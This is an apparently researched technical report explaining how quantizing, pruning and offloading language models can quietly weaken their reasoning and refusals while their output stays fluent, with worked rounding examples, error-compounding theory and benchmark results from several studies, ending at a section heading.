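# Hidden loss of reasoning and safety in compressed and offloaded language models

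## How language models are compressed and offloaded

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer has to read from memory as it produces each token. Compression reduces the space the weights take up. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights. Offloading keeps part of the model on slower, cheaper storage. People use these methods because the original models are large. According to *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026), Qwen-3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion weights, takes up 159.4 GB, which is more memory than most personal computers have.

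A compressed model can still write well but give worse answers. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. In one test problem, a woman walks four miles every third day, and the model must find the fewest miles she can walk in February. The 16-bit model assumed 28 days, listed every third date from the 3rd to the 27th, counted nine days and correctly answered 36 miles. The 4-bit model made the same assumption and laid out its steps in the same style, but its list stopped at the 24th, so it counted eight days, multiplied correctly and answered 32 miles.

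A reader would notice nothing wrong with the second answer without recounting the days. Its layout is tidy partly because Li and colleagues had first trained both versions to write in numbered steps. This single pair of answers shows what such a slip looks like, but not how often slips happen.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16. To get from one to the other, a program takes a group of weights and picks one number, the scale, for the whole group. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, and stores the integers together with the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale to get an approximate weight back. For a weight $w$ and a scale $s$:

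$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

Suppose the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07 are stored as a group, using integers from −7 to 7. The weight with the largest absolute value, −0.50, must map to the end of that range, so the scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.0714. Adding a fifth weight of 3.5 to the group increases the scale to 3.5/7, or 0.5.

| Original weight | Integer at scale 0.0714 | Restored weight | Integer at scale 0.5 | Restored weight |
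|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −7 | −0.500 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.33 | 5 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 3.5 |

Without the large weight, quantization changes none of the four small weights by more than 0.03. With it, two of them become zero and the 0.33 weight increases by half. The large weight is preserved exactly, and all of the error is in the small weights that share its scale. This is why outliers, the few values much larger than the rest, matter so much in quantization.

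*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives a general rule for the size of the rounding error. If $a$ is the largest magnitude in the group and $b$ is the number of bits, neighboring allowed values are about $2a/(2^b-1)$ apart, and the variance of the rounding error is about the square of that gap divided by 12. One extra bit therefore cuts the variance roughly fourfold, while an outlier seven times larger than the other weights, as in the example, raises it 49-fold. The rule assumes that errors are spread evenly across the gap, which is only approximately true for real weights.

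Small groups limit the harm from an outlier because fewer weights share its scale, but each extra group requires storing another scale. In the basic formats of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, 32 weights share one scale. Some of these formats also store an offset, so the allowed values need not center on zero.

### Number formats

Most developers release model weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its size and some significand bits that hold its digits. FP32, the 32-bit version, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 significand bits. BF16, the usual format for releases, keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 significand bits, so it covers the same range with fewer digits. FP8 takes half the storage of BF16, and the variant commonly used to run models has 4 exponent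 bits and 3 significand bits. FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. INT8 and INT4 are integers with a scale, as in the table above. Their allowed values are evenly spaced, whereas those of FP4 are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

FP4 numbers also need scales. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the total storage to 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses groups of 16 and adds a second, coarser scale, according to *A Dive into LLM Quantization*, a technical article from September 2025.

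People who run models at home mostly use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, with labels such as Q4_K_M. "Q4" gives the nominal width of 4 bits. "K" marks a family of formats that divides the weights into super-blocks of 256, splits those into smaller groups, and often quantizes the groups' scales as well. "M" stands for medium, between a smaller S variant and, at some levels, a larger L. Each level stores different parts of the model in different types, as Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival*, so the average width can differ from the nominal one. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool reports 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose file shrinks from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB. The nominally 2-bit Q2_K comes to 3.16 bits on the same model.

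### Calibration

Plain rounding treats every weight as equally important. Calibration means running sample text through the model first, to find out which numbers the rounding has to treat most carefully. Three methods come up again and again:

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds the weights in one pass, guided by an estimate of how sharply the error grows as the weights move away from their trained values.
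- *AWQ* (2023) uses the sizes of the values flowing through the model to find the roughly 1% of weights that matter most, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less.
- The importance matrix in llama.cpp adds up squared values from a run over a calibration text, and the quantizer then gives more weight to errors where those sums are large.

Frantar and colleagues reported that GPTQ compressed models with up to 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight with negligible accuracy loss. The 4-bit model that left out the 27th of February was also compressed with GPTQ, but it was far smaller.

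Two files with the same label can hold different numbers, depending on whether their makers calibrated them and what sample text they used. The *llama.cpp* guide from the developers of Qwen, a family of open models, recommends text that represents the intended use. It also says that a particular mixture of formats sometimes "just does not work", and that the team leaves those files out of its releases.

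### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the intermediate values it computes from its input, change with every prompt. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, describes activations as harder to quantize because they range more widely and include occasional huge outliers. Engineers write the bit widths of weights and activations together, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. In GGUF files, only the weights are quantized, although llama.cpp temporarily rounds activations during some calculations.

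The KV cache is a third target for compression. It holds the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, which the model reads at every new token. It grows with the length of the text, so long documents and long written reasoning can make it a large part of the memory used. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a main KV cache in FP4. The phrase "4-bit model" usually refers only to the weights, and a service running such a model may store its cache at a different precision.

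### Quantization after training and during it

The rounding example shows post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights without training it further. This takes little compute, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights settle on values that work at low precision.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the procedure for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. At each step it rounds that copy to FP4, converts the result to FP8 and computes the model's output with those values. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the software can't calculate a useful correction through the rounding step. Instead, it calculates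 how the rounded weights should change to reduce the error and applies that correction directly to the 32-bit copy, as though no rounding had taken place. When the model only generates text, it runs on real FP4 weights.

Some developers train in low precision from the start, mainly to make training cheaper. Writers sometimes confuse this with introducing low precision later in training. Together AI describes DeepSeek-V4 as trained natively in FP4, but DeepSeek reports that it introduced FP4 in post-training, the later stage that adjusts an already trained model, and applied it only to the expert weights and one part of the attention mechanism.

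A low-precision model is not necessarily a degraded one. OpenAI post-trained its two open gpt-oss models with the expert weights already in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The experts hold more than 90% of the weights, and the larger model, with 116.8 billion weights, fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The right baseline for any comparison is the full-precision reference, meaning the model as its developer released it. For most models that is a 16-bit file, and for gpt-oss it is mostly a 4-bit one. The risk begins when somebody else rounds the numbers after the developer has finished, whether or not the developer had already rounded them.

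### Pruning and offloading

Quantization reduces the number of bits per weight, while pruning reduces the number of weights, according to Modular's *llm quantization* page. Pruning can remove single weights, rows and columns of the weight matrices, or whole layers, and developers often train the pruned model a little more to repair the damage. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested examples of all three kinds of pruning alongside quantization. A pruned model can keep its 16-bit numbers, so you can't tell from a file's precision whether the model has been pruned.

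Offloading keeps part of a model in ordinary memory or on disk and moves it to the processor when needed. Moving weights does not change them, so offloading can in principle slow a model down without changing its answers, although some systems take shortcuts that do change the computation. In practice, people often combine offloading with quantization. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a system that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model in the 750-billion-weight class, on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Even at 2 bits each, that many weights would need close to 190 GB. The system keeps 6.9 GiB of constantly used layers in memory without loss, leaves other weights on the laptop's drive, and reduces the experts from their original FP4 to between 2 and 4 bits. Its developers chose the widths by running real layers with the original and the converted experts and comparing the results for each layer.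 If such a system gives a worse answer than the original model, the cause may be the second rounding of the experts rather than the use of the drive. llama.cpp uses "offloading" for the opposite move, from ordinary memory onto the graphics processor.

### What silent degradation means

Fluent text is grammatical, coherent and on topic. A reader can judge fluency without knowing whether the text is true. For example, the text with the miscounted walks in February is fluent despite the error.

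Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower perplexity is better. KL divergence measures how far a changed model's predictions differ from those of the reference model. At each position, it is the sum of $p \ln(p/q)$ over every possible next token, where $p$ is the reference model's probability for that token and $q$ is the changed model's. It is zero only where the two models give identical probabilities.

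Two models can have the same perplexity but make different predictions. Suppose a language has only two words and the test text is two tokens long. The reference model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a compressed version gives them 0.4 and 0.4. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so both models have a perplexity of 2.5. The average KL divergence is about 0.21, because the compressed model gives the first correct token a much lower probability and the second a higher one. Dutta and colleagues call perplexity and accuracy capability metrics, since they score one model by itself, and call KL divergence a distance metric.

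Dutta and colleagues' other distance metric counts answer flips. A flip is a question that either the reference model or the changed model answers correctly, but not both. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, there are twenty flips but total accuracy stays the same. The metric leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaces another. Including them would raise the counts on multiple-choice tests by a further 20 to 40%.

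Compression and offloading may weaken a model's reasoning and its refusals. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, like the numbered steps about February. An early mistake in it can carry through to the end. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model declines. A compressed model that has lost some of this training may comply with harmful requests while still writing fluently.

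Silent degradation is a loss of reasoning or safety behavior, relative to the full-precision reference, that does not show up in the fluency of the output or in routine quality measures (here, perplexity and total accuracy on standard tests). The term excludes mistakes that the reference also makes and damage so severe that the model produces obvious gibberish. Dutta and colleagues describe an example. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model, scored within 1% of the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Yet when a prompt asked for only those books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included titles from 1954 and omitted one from 1997, while the original answered correctly.

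Someone who downloads a model file can look up its format and, with enough memory, run the reference model alongside it. A user of an endpoint, which is a provider's hosted copy of a model reached over the internet, depends on what the provider discloses. Together AI publicly lists the precision of many of its models. If a provider doesn't publish this information, the user can judge the model only by the text it produces.

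## Theory of why fluent text can hide weaker reasoning

A quantized model can keep its grammar but lose some of its arithmetic, even though rounding its weights slightly changes every prediction it makes. The explanation lies partly in the usual quality measures, which average over many tokens, and partly in how a model chooses one token over another.

### Averaging over tokens

Researchers measure log-probability in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A token that loses 1 nat becomes about 2.7 times less likely, so a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.33. Suppose quantization does this to 1 token in 100 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.01, and perplexity rises by a factor of

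$$e^{0.01} \approx 1.010$$

An increase of 1% can matter because a model may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. About 50 of them would be tokens of this kind, and if one is a digit that later steps depend on, the final answer may be wrong.

Even the 1% can disappear if gains on some tokens offset losses on others, as in the earlier example of a two-word language. Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantization changed the log-probability of each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, and the changes looked like symmetric noise. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise is. They offer the comparison to noise as an analogy, not an exact description of what compression does.

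KL divergence avoids the cancellation because it is never negative at any token, but people usually report it as an average too. An average of 0.01 nats could come from 0.01 at every token, or from 1 at every hundredth token and 0 elsewhere. Almeida Felicio (2026) found in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, models are nearly certain of most tokens and most of the divergence comes from a few tokens, while on ordinary prose it is spread more evenly. Almeida Felicio recommends reporting total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

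There is also some evidence that average perplexity mostly reflects tokens that matter little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Fang and colleagues that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Lower perplexity on those tokens was closely associated with success on long-context tasks (a correlation of −0.96), while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it. Still, the averaging argument shows only that perplexity can miss damage, since the 50 weakened tokens could be harmless choices, such as between "so" and "therefore".

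### Compounding over many steps

Suppose a problem takes $t$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of success is $p^t$. A small drop in $p$ then matters much more in a long chain than in a short one:

| Steps | Success at 0.999 per step | Success at 0.995 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

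A test of single steps would have to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points between per-step accuracies of 0.999 and 0.995, which grows to 45 points over 200 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest chain a model completes with success rate $s$, which is about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps for a per-step accuracy of $p$. For a success rate of 50%, that is 693 steps at 0.999 and 138 at 0.995.

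The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total as the words came in, one per turn. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% reliable on each turn, the drop would have taken 69 turns.

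To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. On *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, accuracy generally fell faster with length than a constant error rate would imply, which is consistent with this effect. When earlier errors make later ones more likely, the simple formula understates the harm from a few extra early mistakes.

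### Correcting mistakes

Other departures from the formula make long chains safer. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that grammar and context almost determine most tokens, and that only a few key tokens carry the reasoning. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write the chance of a correct answer as

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on key tokens and on all others. If $e_{\text{non}}$ is close to zero, the length of the text hardly matters. A 5,000-token answer with 20 key tokens, each 99.5% reliable, would be right about 90% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this model from other groups' findings and have not fitted it to a benchmark.

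Models can also correct their own mistakes. If a model repairs nine out of ten errors, a 200-step chain behaves roughly like a 20-step chain without repairs. In the table above, success over 200 steps would then rise from 0.82 to about 0.98 for the original model and from 0.37 to about 0.90 for the compressed one. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to about 8, provided that the compressed model repairs errors as well as the original.

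Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, observed something close to this in agents that call software tools to help a simulated customer. They compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of several models. In the worst case, Gemma-4-31B on telecom problems, failed tool calls rose from 1.45 per conversation at 16 bits to 3.64 at 4 bits. Both versions recovered after a failure 55% of the time, and the benchmark allows ten failed calls, so the final score barely moved, from 66.7% to 65.4%. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same logs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. This is good evidence that recovery can hide damage, but most of it comes from one of the ten combinations of model and task they tried. In eight of the others, the rate of failed calls did not rise significantly.

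Reconsidering an answer does not always help. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 3-bit quantization of a small reasoning model raised the number of problems on which it found the right answer and then abandoned it from 19 to 139. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports that quantization-aware training increased the error at each step but reduced the amplification of errors between steps by more, so overall performance improved. If errors compound, we should therefore expect losses to grow with length where mistakes persist, but they may stay small where the model can catch its mistakes.

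### Decision margins

Neither averaging nor compounding explains why the text stays fluent. For that, one has to look at how a model picks a token. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. If the model always picks the top token, rounding changes its choice only by moving that difference past zero (or, less often, by lifting a third token above both). If the rounding error in a margin $m$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a changed choice is

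$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

After "Paris is the capital", a model might give "of" a probability of 0.98 and the runner-up 0.01, a margin of 4.6. Elsewhere two tokens might have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, a margin of only 0.12. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, rounding would switch the close pair about 41% of the time and would almost never replace "of". Grammar gives many tokens wide margins like this, so sentences stay grammatical. When a close choice switches, the original model gave the new token nearly as high a probability, so it usually reads naturally, whether it is a harmless synonym or a wrong digit.

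The evidence for this account is fairly strong. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can compare them. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of changed decisions had an original margin of less than $2\sigma$. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) compared the top tokens of simulated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, at 36,724 points in its GSM8K solutions. The top token differed at 3.79% of these points, and the 15% of points with the smallest margins contained 94% of the differences.

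Many of these differences are trivial. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, the 8-bit version continued "Billy" with "helps" and the 4-bit version with "can". Accuracy on 150 problems nevertheless fell from 64.0% to 55.3%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Jang and colleagues' agents fit the same pattern. The 4-bit Gemma model called tools outside its permitted list 1,646 times, against 649 for the original, but only three of those calls used a name the original had never tried. Rounding seems to have made existing mistakes more frequent and added almost no new kinds. The logs did not include token probabilities, so this support is indirect. A related Gemma model with nearly the same original error rate got only slightly worse after rounding, which suggests that a model's original error rate does not indicate how many of its correct choices were close.

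The same argument applies to safety. If a model is only slightly more likely to refuse a request than to comply, rounding could make it comply, and its reply would be just as fluent. Experiments on refusals are needed to measure how small that difference in likelihood is.

### Answer flips at equal accuracy

Margins also explain why accuracy can stay nearly constant while many answers change. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy mostly moved by 2 points or less, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Random disturbances would be expected to lower accuracy, because a model usually starts with more right answers than wrong ones, and on a four-option question a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones.

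Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On MMLU, the original Llama-2-70B-chat gave its first choice a probability 0.758 higher than its second when it was right, but only 0.434 higher when it was wrong. One 4-bit version accordingly changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

If the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, those rates mean that the 4-bit version loses 30 right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 become correct, it gains 26. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, from 60.0% to 59.6%, although 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Half is a generous assumption, since random choice among the remaining options would give a third, but Dutta and colleagues found that the true share is typically higher than a third because those options are not equally likely.

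How far lucky corrections offset new errors depends on the format of the test. A wrong answer is less likely to become right by luck on an arithmetic problem than on a multiple-choice question, so equal accuracy on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model can still do long calculations. Dutta and colleagues found flips on 12 to 30% of GSM8K math problems with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of their larger models, but on only 2 to 4% of questions in TriviaQA, an easier test of general knowledge.

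### Signal and noise inside the network

So far $\sigma$ has simply been a given. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, try to explain where the noise comes from and why it varies. They treat the full-precision model's internal values as the signal and the errors from rounding as noise. For each part of the network, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

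$$\text{SNR} = M + S - N$$

Here $M$ is the size of the original weights relative to their rounding errors, $S$ measures how strongly a task's activations excite the original weights, and $N$ measures how strongly the same activations excite the errors. Using fewer bits mainly lowers $M$. For a given compressed model, only $S$ and $N$ vary by task, so the model can be noisier on one task than on another. Zhou and colleagues compared three datasets and found that GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mostly because its $N$ was high.

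The noise then passes through the layers. If $R_l$ is the ratio of noise to signal entering layer $l$, then approximately

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

where $Q_l$ is the noise that the layer adds and $G_l$ is the factor by which it multiplies the noise it receives. Small differences in $G$ matter a great deal. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01, the final ratio is 0.30 when $G$ is 1, about 0.10 when $G$ is 0.9, and about 1.64 when $G$ is 1.1, at which point there is more noise than signal. This is compounding within the calculation of a single token, before any compounding between steps of reasoning.

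In small Qwen3 models, the middle layers kept amplifying the noise, whereas in larger ones they mostly left it unchanged or slightly reduced it. Consistent with this, the 0.6-billion-weight model kept 70.8% of its above-chance performance at 4 bits, while the 14-billion-weight model kept 98.1%. At 3 bits, the 14-billion-weight model kept 93.7% on commonsense questions but 86.4% on reasoning tests. Zhou and colleagues found that ranking compressed models by signal-to-noise ratio usually gives the same order as ranking them by test results. They leave to future work whether the noise they measured causes the lower scores.

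### Gradual degradation and collapse

The picture of a faint signal under noise no longer fits when a model is compressed to too few bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on completing simple facts, such as the capital of a country. When the 4-bit version got one wrong, the correct answer was usually only a few places down, still among its top candidates. In the 2-bit version, the correct answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common filler such as "the" and full stops.

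They call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse, and their interventions suggest that the two differ in kind. Copying clean internal values from the 16-bit model into the right place in the 4-bit model restored the correct answer, so the later layers still worked. Doing the same to the 2-bit model had little effect. A repair that kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision and amplified the model's most confident internal prediction fixed 64 to 81% of the facts that four 4-bit models had lost, but it did not rescue the 2-bit models. Rounding only the first two of 32 layers to 2 bits ruined most of the answers that the 4-bit model still got right.

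Silent degradation is a form of the milder failure, in which the network still works but its close decisions become less reliable. No fixed number of bits separates the two failures. Zhou and colleagues tested the recall of single facts, so we don't yet know how either failure appears in long reasoning.

### Predictions for experiments

If compounding matters, a compressed model should lose more accuracy on problems with more steps. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted GSM8K problems by the number of steps in the solution. The 4-bit version of Mistral-7B lost 6.9% of the original's accuracy on problems with one or two steps and 11.6% on those with three or four. This is weak evidence of compounding, though they regard it as direct proof. The absolute losses were 4.0 and 5.0 percentage points, a difference well within sampling error, and the original model did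 so badly on longer problems that little can be learned from the comparison there. They also found no consistent loss of accuracy in models with 14 to 72 billion weights.

The compounding and margin explanations both predict larger losses on harder problems. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *InfiJanice* that Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.56% of its accuracy on GSM8K under 4-bit AWQ, but 8.44% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Under an 8-bit method, it lost less than 1% on either. Harder problems usually need more steps and also leave the model less sure of each one, so this result fits either explanation. Testing a model and its quantized copy on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task would separate the two better, because that task gets longer without any single step getting harder.

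The theory also suggests that bigger models should degrade less, that comparing a model with the reference should reveal changes that perplexity misses, and that recovery should matter most where a task leaves room for it. It cannot predict how many close decisions a particular model will face in a particular job, or how a changed decision will affect the result. In Almeida Felicio's example from Gemma-3-4B, two pruning methods moved the model equally far from the original on GSM8K, as measured by KL divergence, and changed nearly the same share of its tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8.

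## Experiments on reasoning accuracy at lower precision

Results are broadly consistent on how accuracy falls with precision. At 8 bits, most experiments show no loss. At 4 bits, models with 7 billion weights or more usually lose up to about 3 percentage points on reasoning tests, while smaller models sometimes lose much more. At 3 bits, losses range from 2 to 27 points, and at 1 bit, a model that normally does well on graduate-level science questions does no better than guessing. Results are less consistent on which tasks lose the most accuracy, partly because many of the tests are too small to detect a loss of a few points.

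### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Six are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B from the Qwen team, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. GSM8K was the easiest of the five tests. The others were MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty), AIME-120 (120 problems from a hard American school competition), GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

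The table gives each model's average over the five tests, then the change in percentage points under four settings. FlatQuant, the method in the last column, transforms weights and activations before rounding to reduce the error that outliers cause.

| Model | 16-bit average | 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 4-bit weights, activations and cache (FlatQuant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
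| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 59.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −27.0 | −5.8 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 74.1 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −9.3 | −3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | −1.6 | −5.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |

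Every model stayed within 1 point of its reference when the best method was used with 8 bits for weights, activations and cache. Liu and colleagues also call 4-bit weights nearly lossless, which fits the Qwen models better than the Llama ones. The smaller Llama lost 3.4 points under AWQ, which falls in their "risky" category. Larger Qwen models generally lost less than smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold across families. At 3 bits, the 70B Llama lost more than the 14B Qwen.

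A large model that has lost accuracy through compression can still outperform an uncompressed small model. The two 32B models at 3 bits take up about as much memory as the 7B model at 16 bits, but they scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning leaves a model more fragile than distillation does. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ lost 15 points on AIME-120 and the distilled 32B Qwen lost 10. But under GPTQ the distilled model lost more, solving five fewer of the 120 problems while QwQ solved one fewer. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the study included only one reinforcement-learning model.

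Storing the KV cache at 4 bits lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in models of 14B and above under the better method. In the 7B Qwen, QuaRot cut the average from 63.3% to 6.3%, while a version of KVQuant kept it at 61.6%. The drop occurred because this model adds very large constants to its keys and values. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a related Qwen model, whose MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to zero with a 4-bit cache and recovered to 65.9% when the first layer's cache was kept at 16 bits. Two other models barely changed. The collapse also raised perplexity 246-fold, which makes this kind of failure easy to catch.

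### Harder and longer tasks

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy losses grow with task difficulty. They report losses on hard tasks up to four times those on easy ones, and some individual gaps are wider. QwQ, for example, lost 15 points on AIME-120 but only 0.4 points on each of MATH-500 and GSM8K.

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on ordinary chat models and came to a different conclusion. They ran 12 models, from 1 to 405 billion weights, on 13 datasets at 8 and 4 bits. Scores did not consistently fall the most on hard tests. Under AWQ, MMLU scores hardly moved, while scores on some easier common-sense tests occasionally fell by more than 3 points. They argue that quantization magnifies a model's existing weaknesses.

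Part of the disagreement comes from measuring losses in points, because a model that already scores low on a test has few points to lose. With 4-bit AWQ weights, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.3 points from a score of 76.7 on GSM8K and 1.7 points from a score of 11.7 on the hardest problems in MATH. It therefore lost 4% of its original score on GSM8K and 14% on the hardest MATH problems.

The two groups also mean different things by a hard task. MMLU requires knowledge, but a model can choose one of its four options without a long calculation. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ParoQuant*, compared long and short answers more directly, using nearly the same set of models for both. On average, 4-bit AWQ lowered scores by 3.3 points on tests with long reasoning and by 1.1 points on tests that need only a few tokens. On MMLU-Pro, one of the long tests, Qwen3-4B fell from 71.0% to 68.2%, which is too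 large a drop to be due to chance on about 12,000 questions. The long tests were also harder, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Lee and colleagues found that quantization reduced GSM8K accuracy much more in a small model than in a large one. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 33.4% to 18.0% under 4-bit AWQ and to 8.0% under GPTQ, while the largest model, at 405B, scored 94.8% both before and after AWQ. The 405B model still had large losses on other tests, and bit width alone was a poor guide to quality. SmoothQuant and FP8 are both 8-bit methods, but SmoothQuant cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 60.0% to 18.2%, while FP8 left it almost unchanged. AWQ at 4 bits also lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 28.7 points.

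### One model from 16 bits to 1

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested a much stronger recent model using quantized files from Unsloth that people download for home use. Judging by their sizes, the nominal 2-bit and 1-bit files average about 3.1 and 1.8 bits per weight, so the "2-bit" file is close to what Liu and colleagues call 3 bits.

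The 17 GB 4-bit file matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. GPQA Diamond scores changed little down to 4 bits and fell slightly at 2 bits. The 2-bit file did as well as the original on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but it did noticeably worse on Terminal-Bench and wrote about a quarter more text on tasks that both versions solved. The 1-bit file scored around chance on GPQA Diamond, and it did worse when allowed to reason for longer. Above 1 bit, the setting for reasoning length affected GPQA scores far more than precision did.

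A second experiment on the same model suggests that 4-bit compression may slightly reduce accuracy. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used up to 64 answers per question, which evens out much of the luck. With 4-bit AWQ weights, the average over seven reasoning tests fell from 80.6% to 79.3%. Scores on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench hardly changed, but the score on the 2026 AIME problems fell from 87.7% to 82.9%. Some of that drop is probably noise, because the score was higher, at 85.4%, when they also compressed another part of the model.

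### Recurrent state in newer architectures

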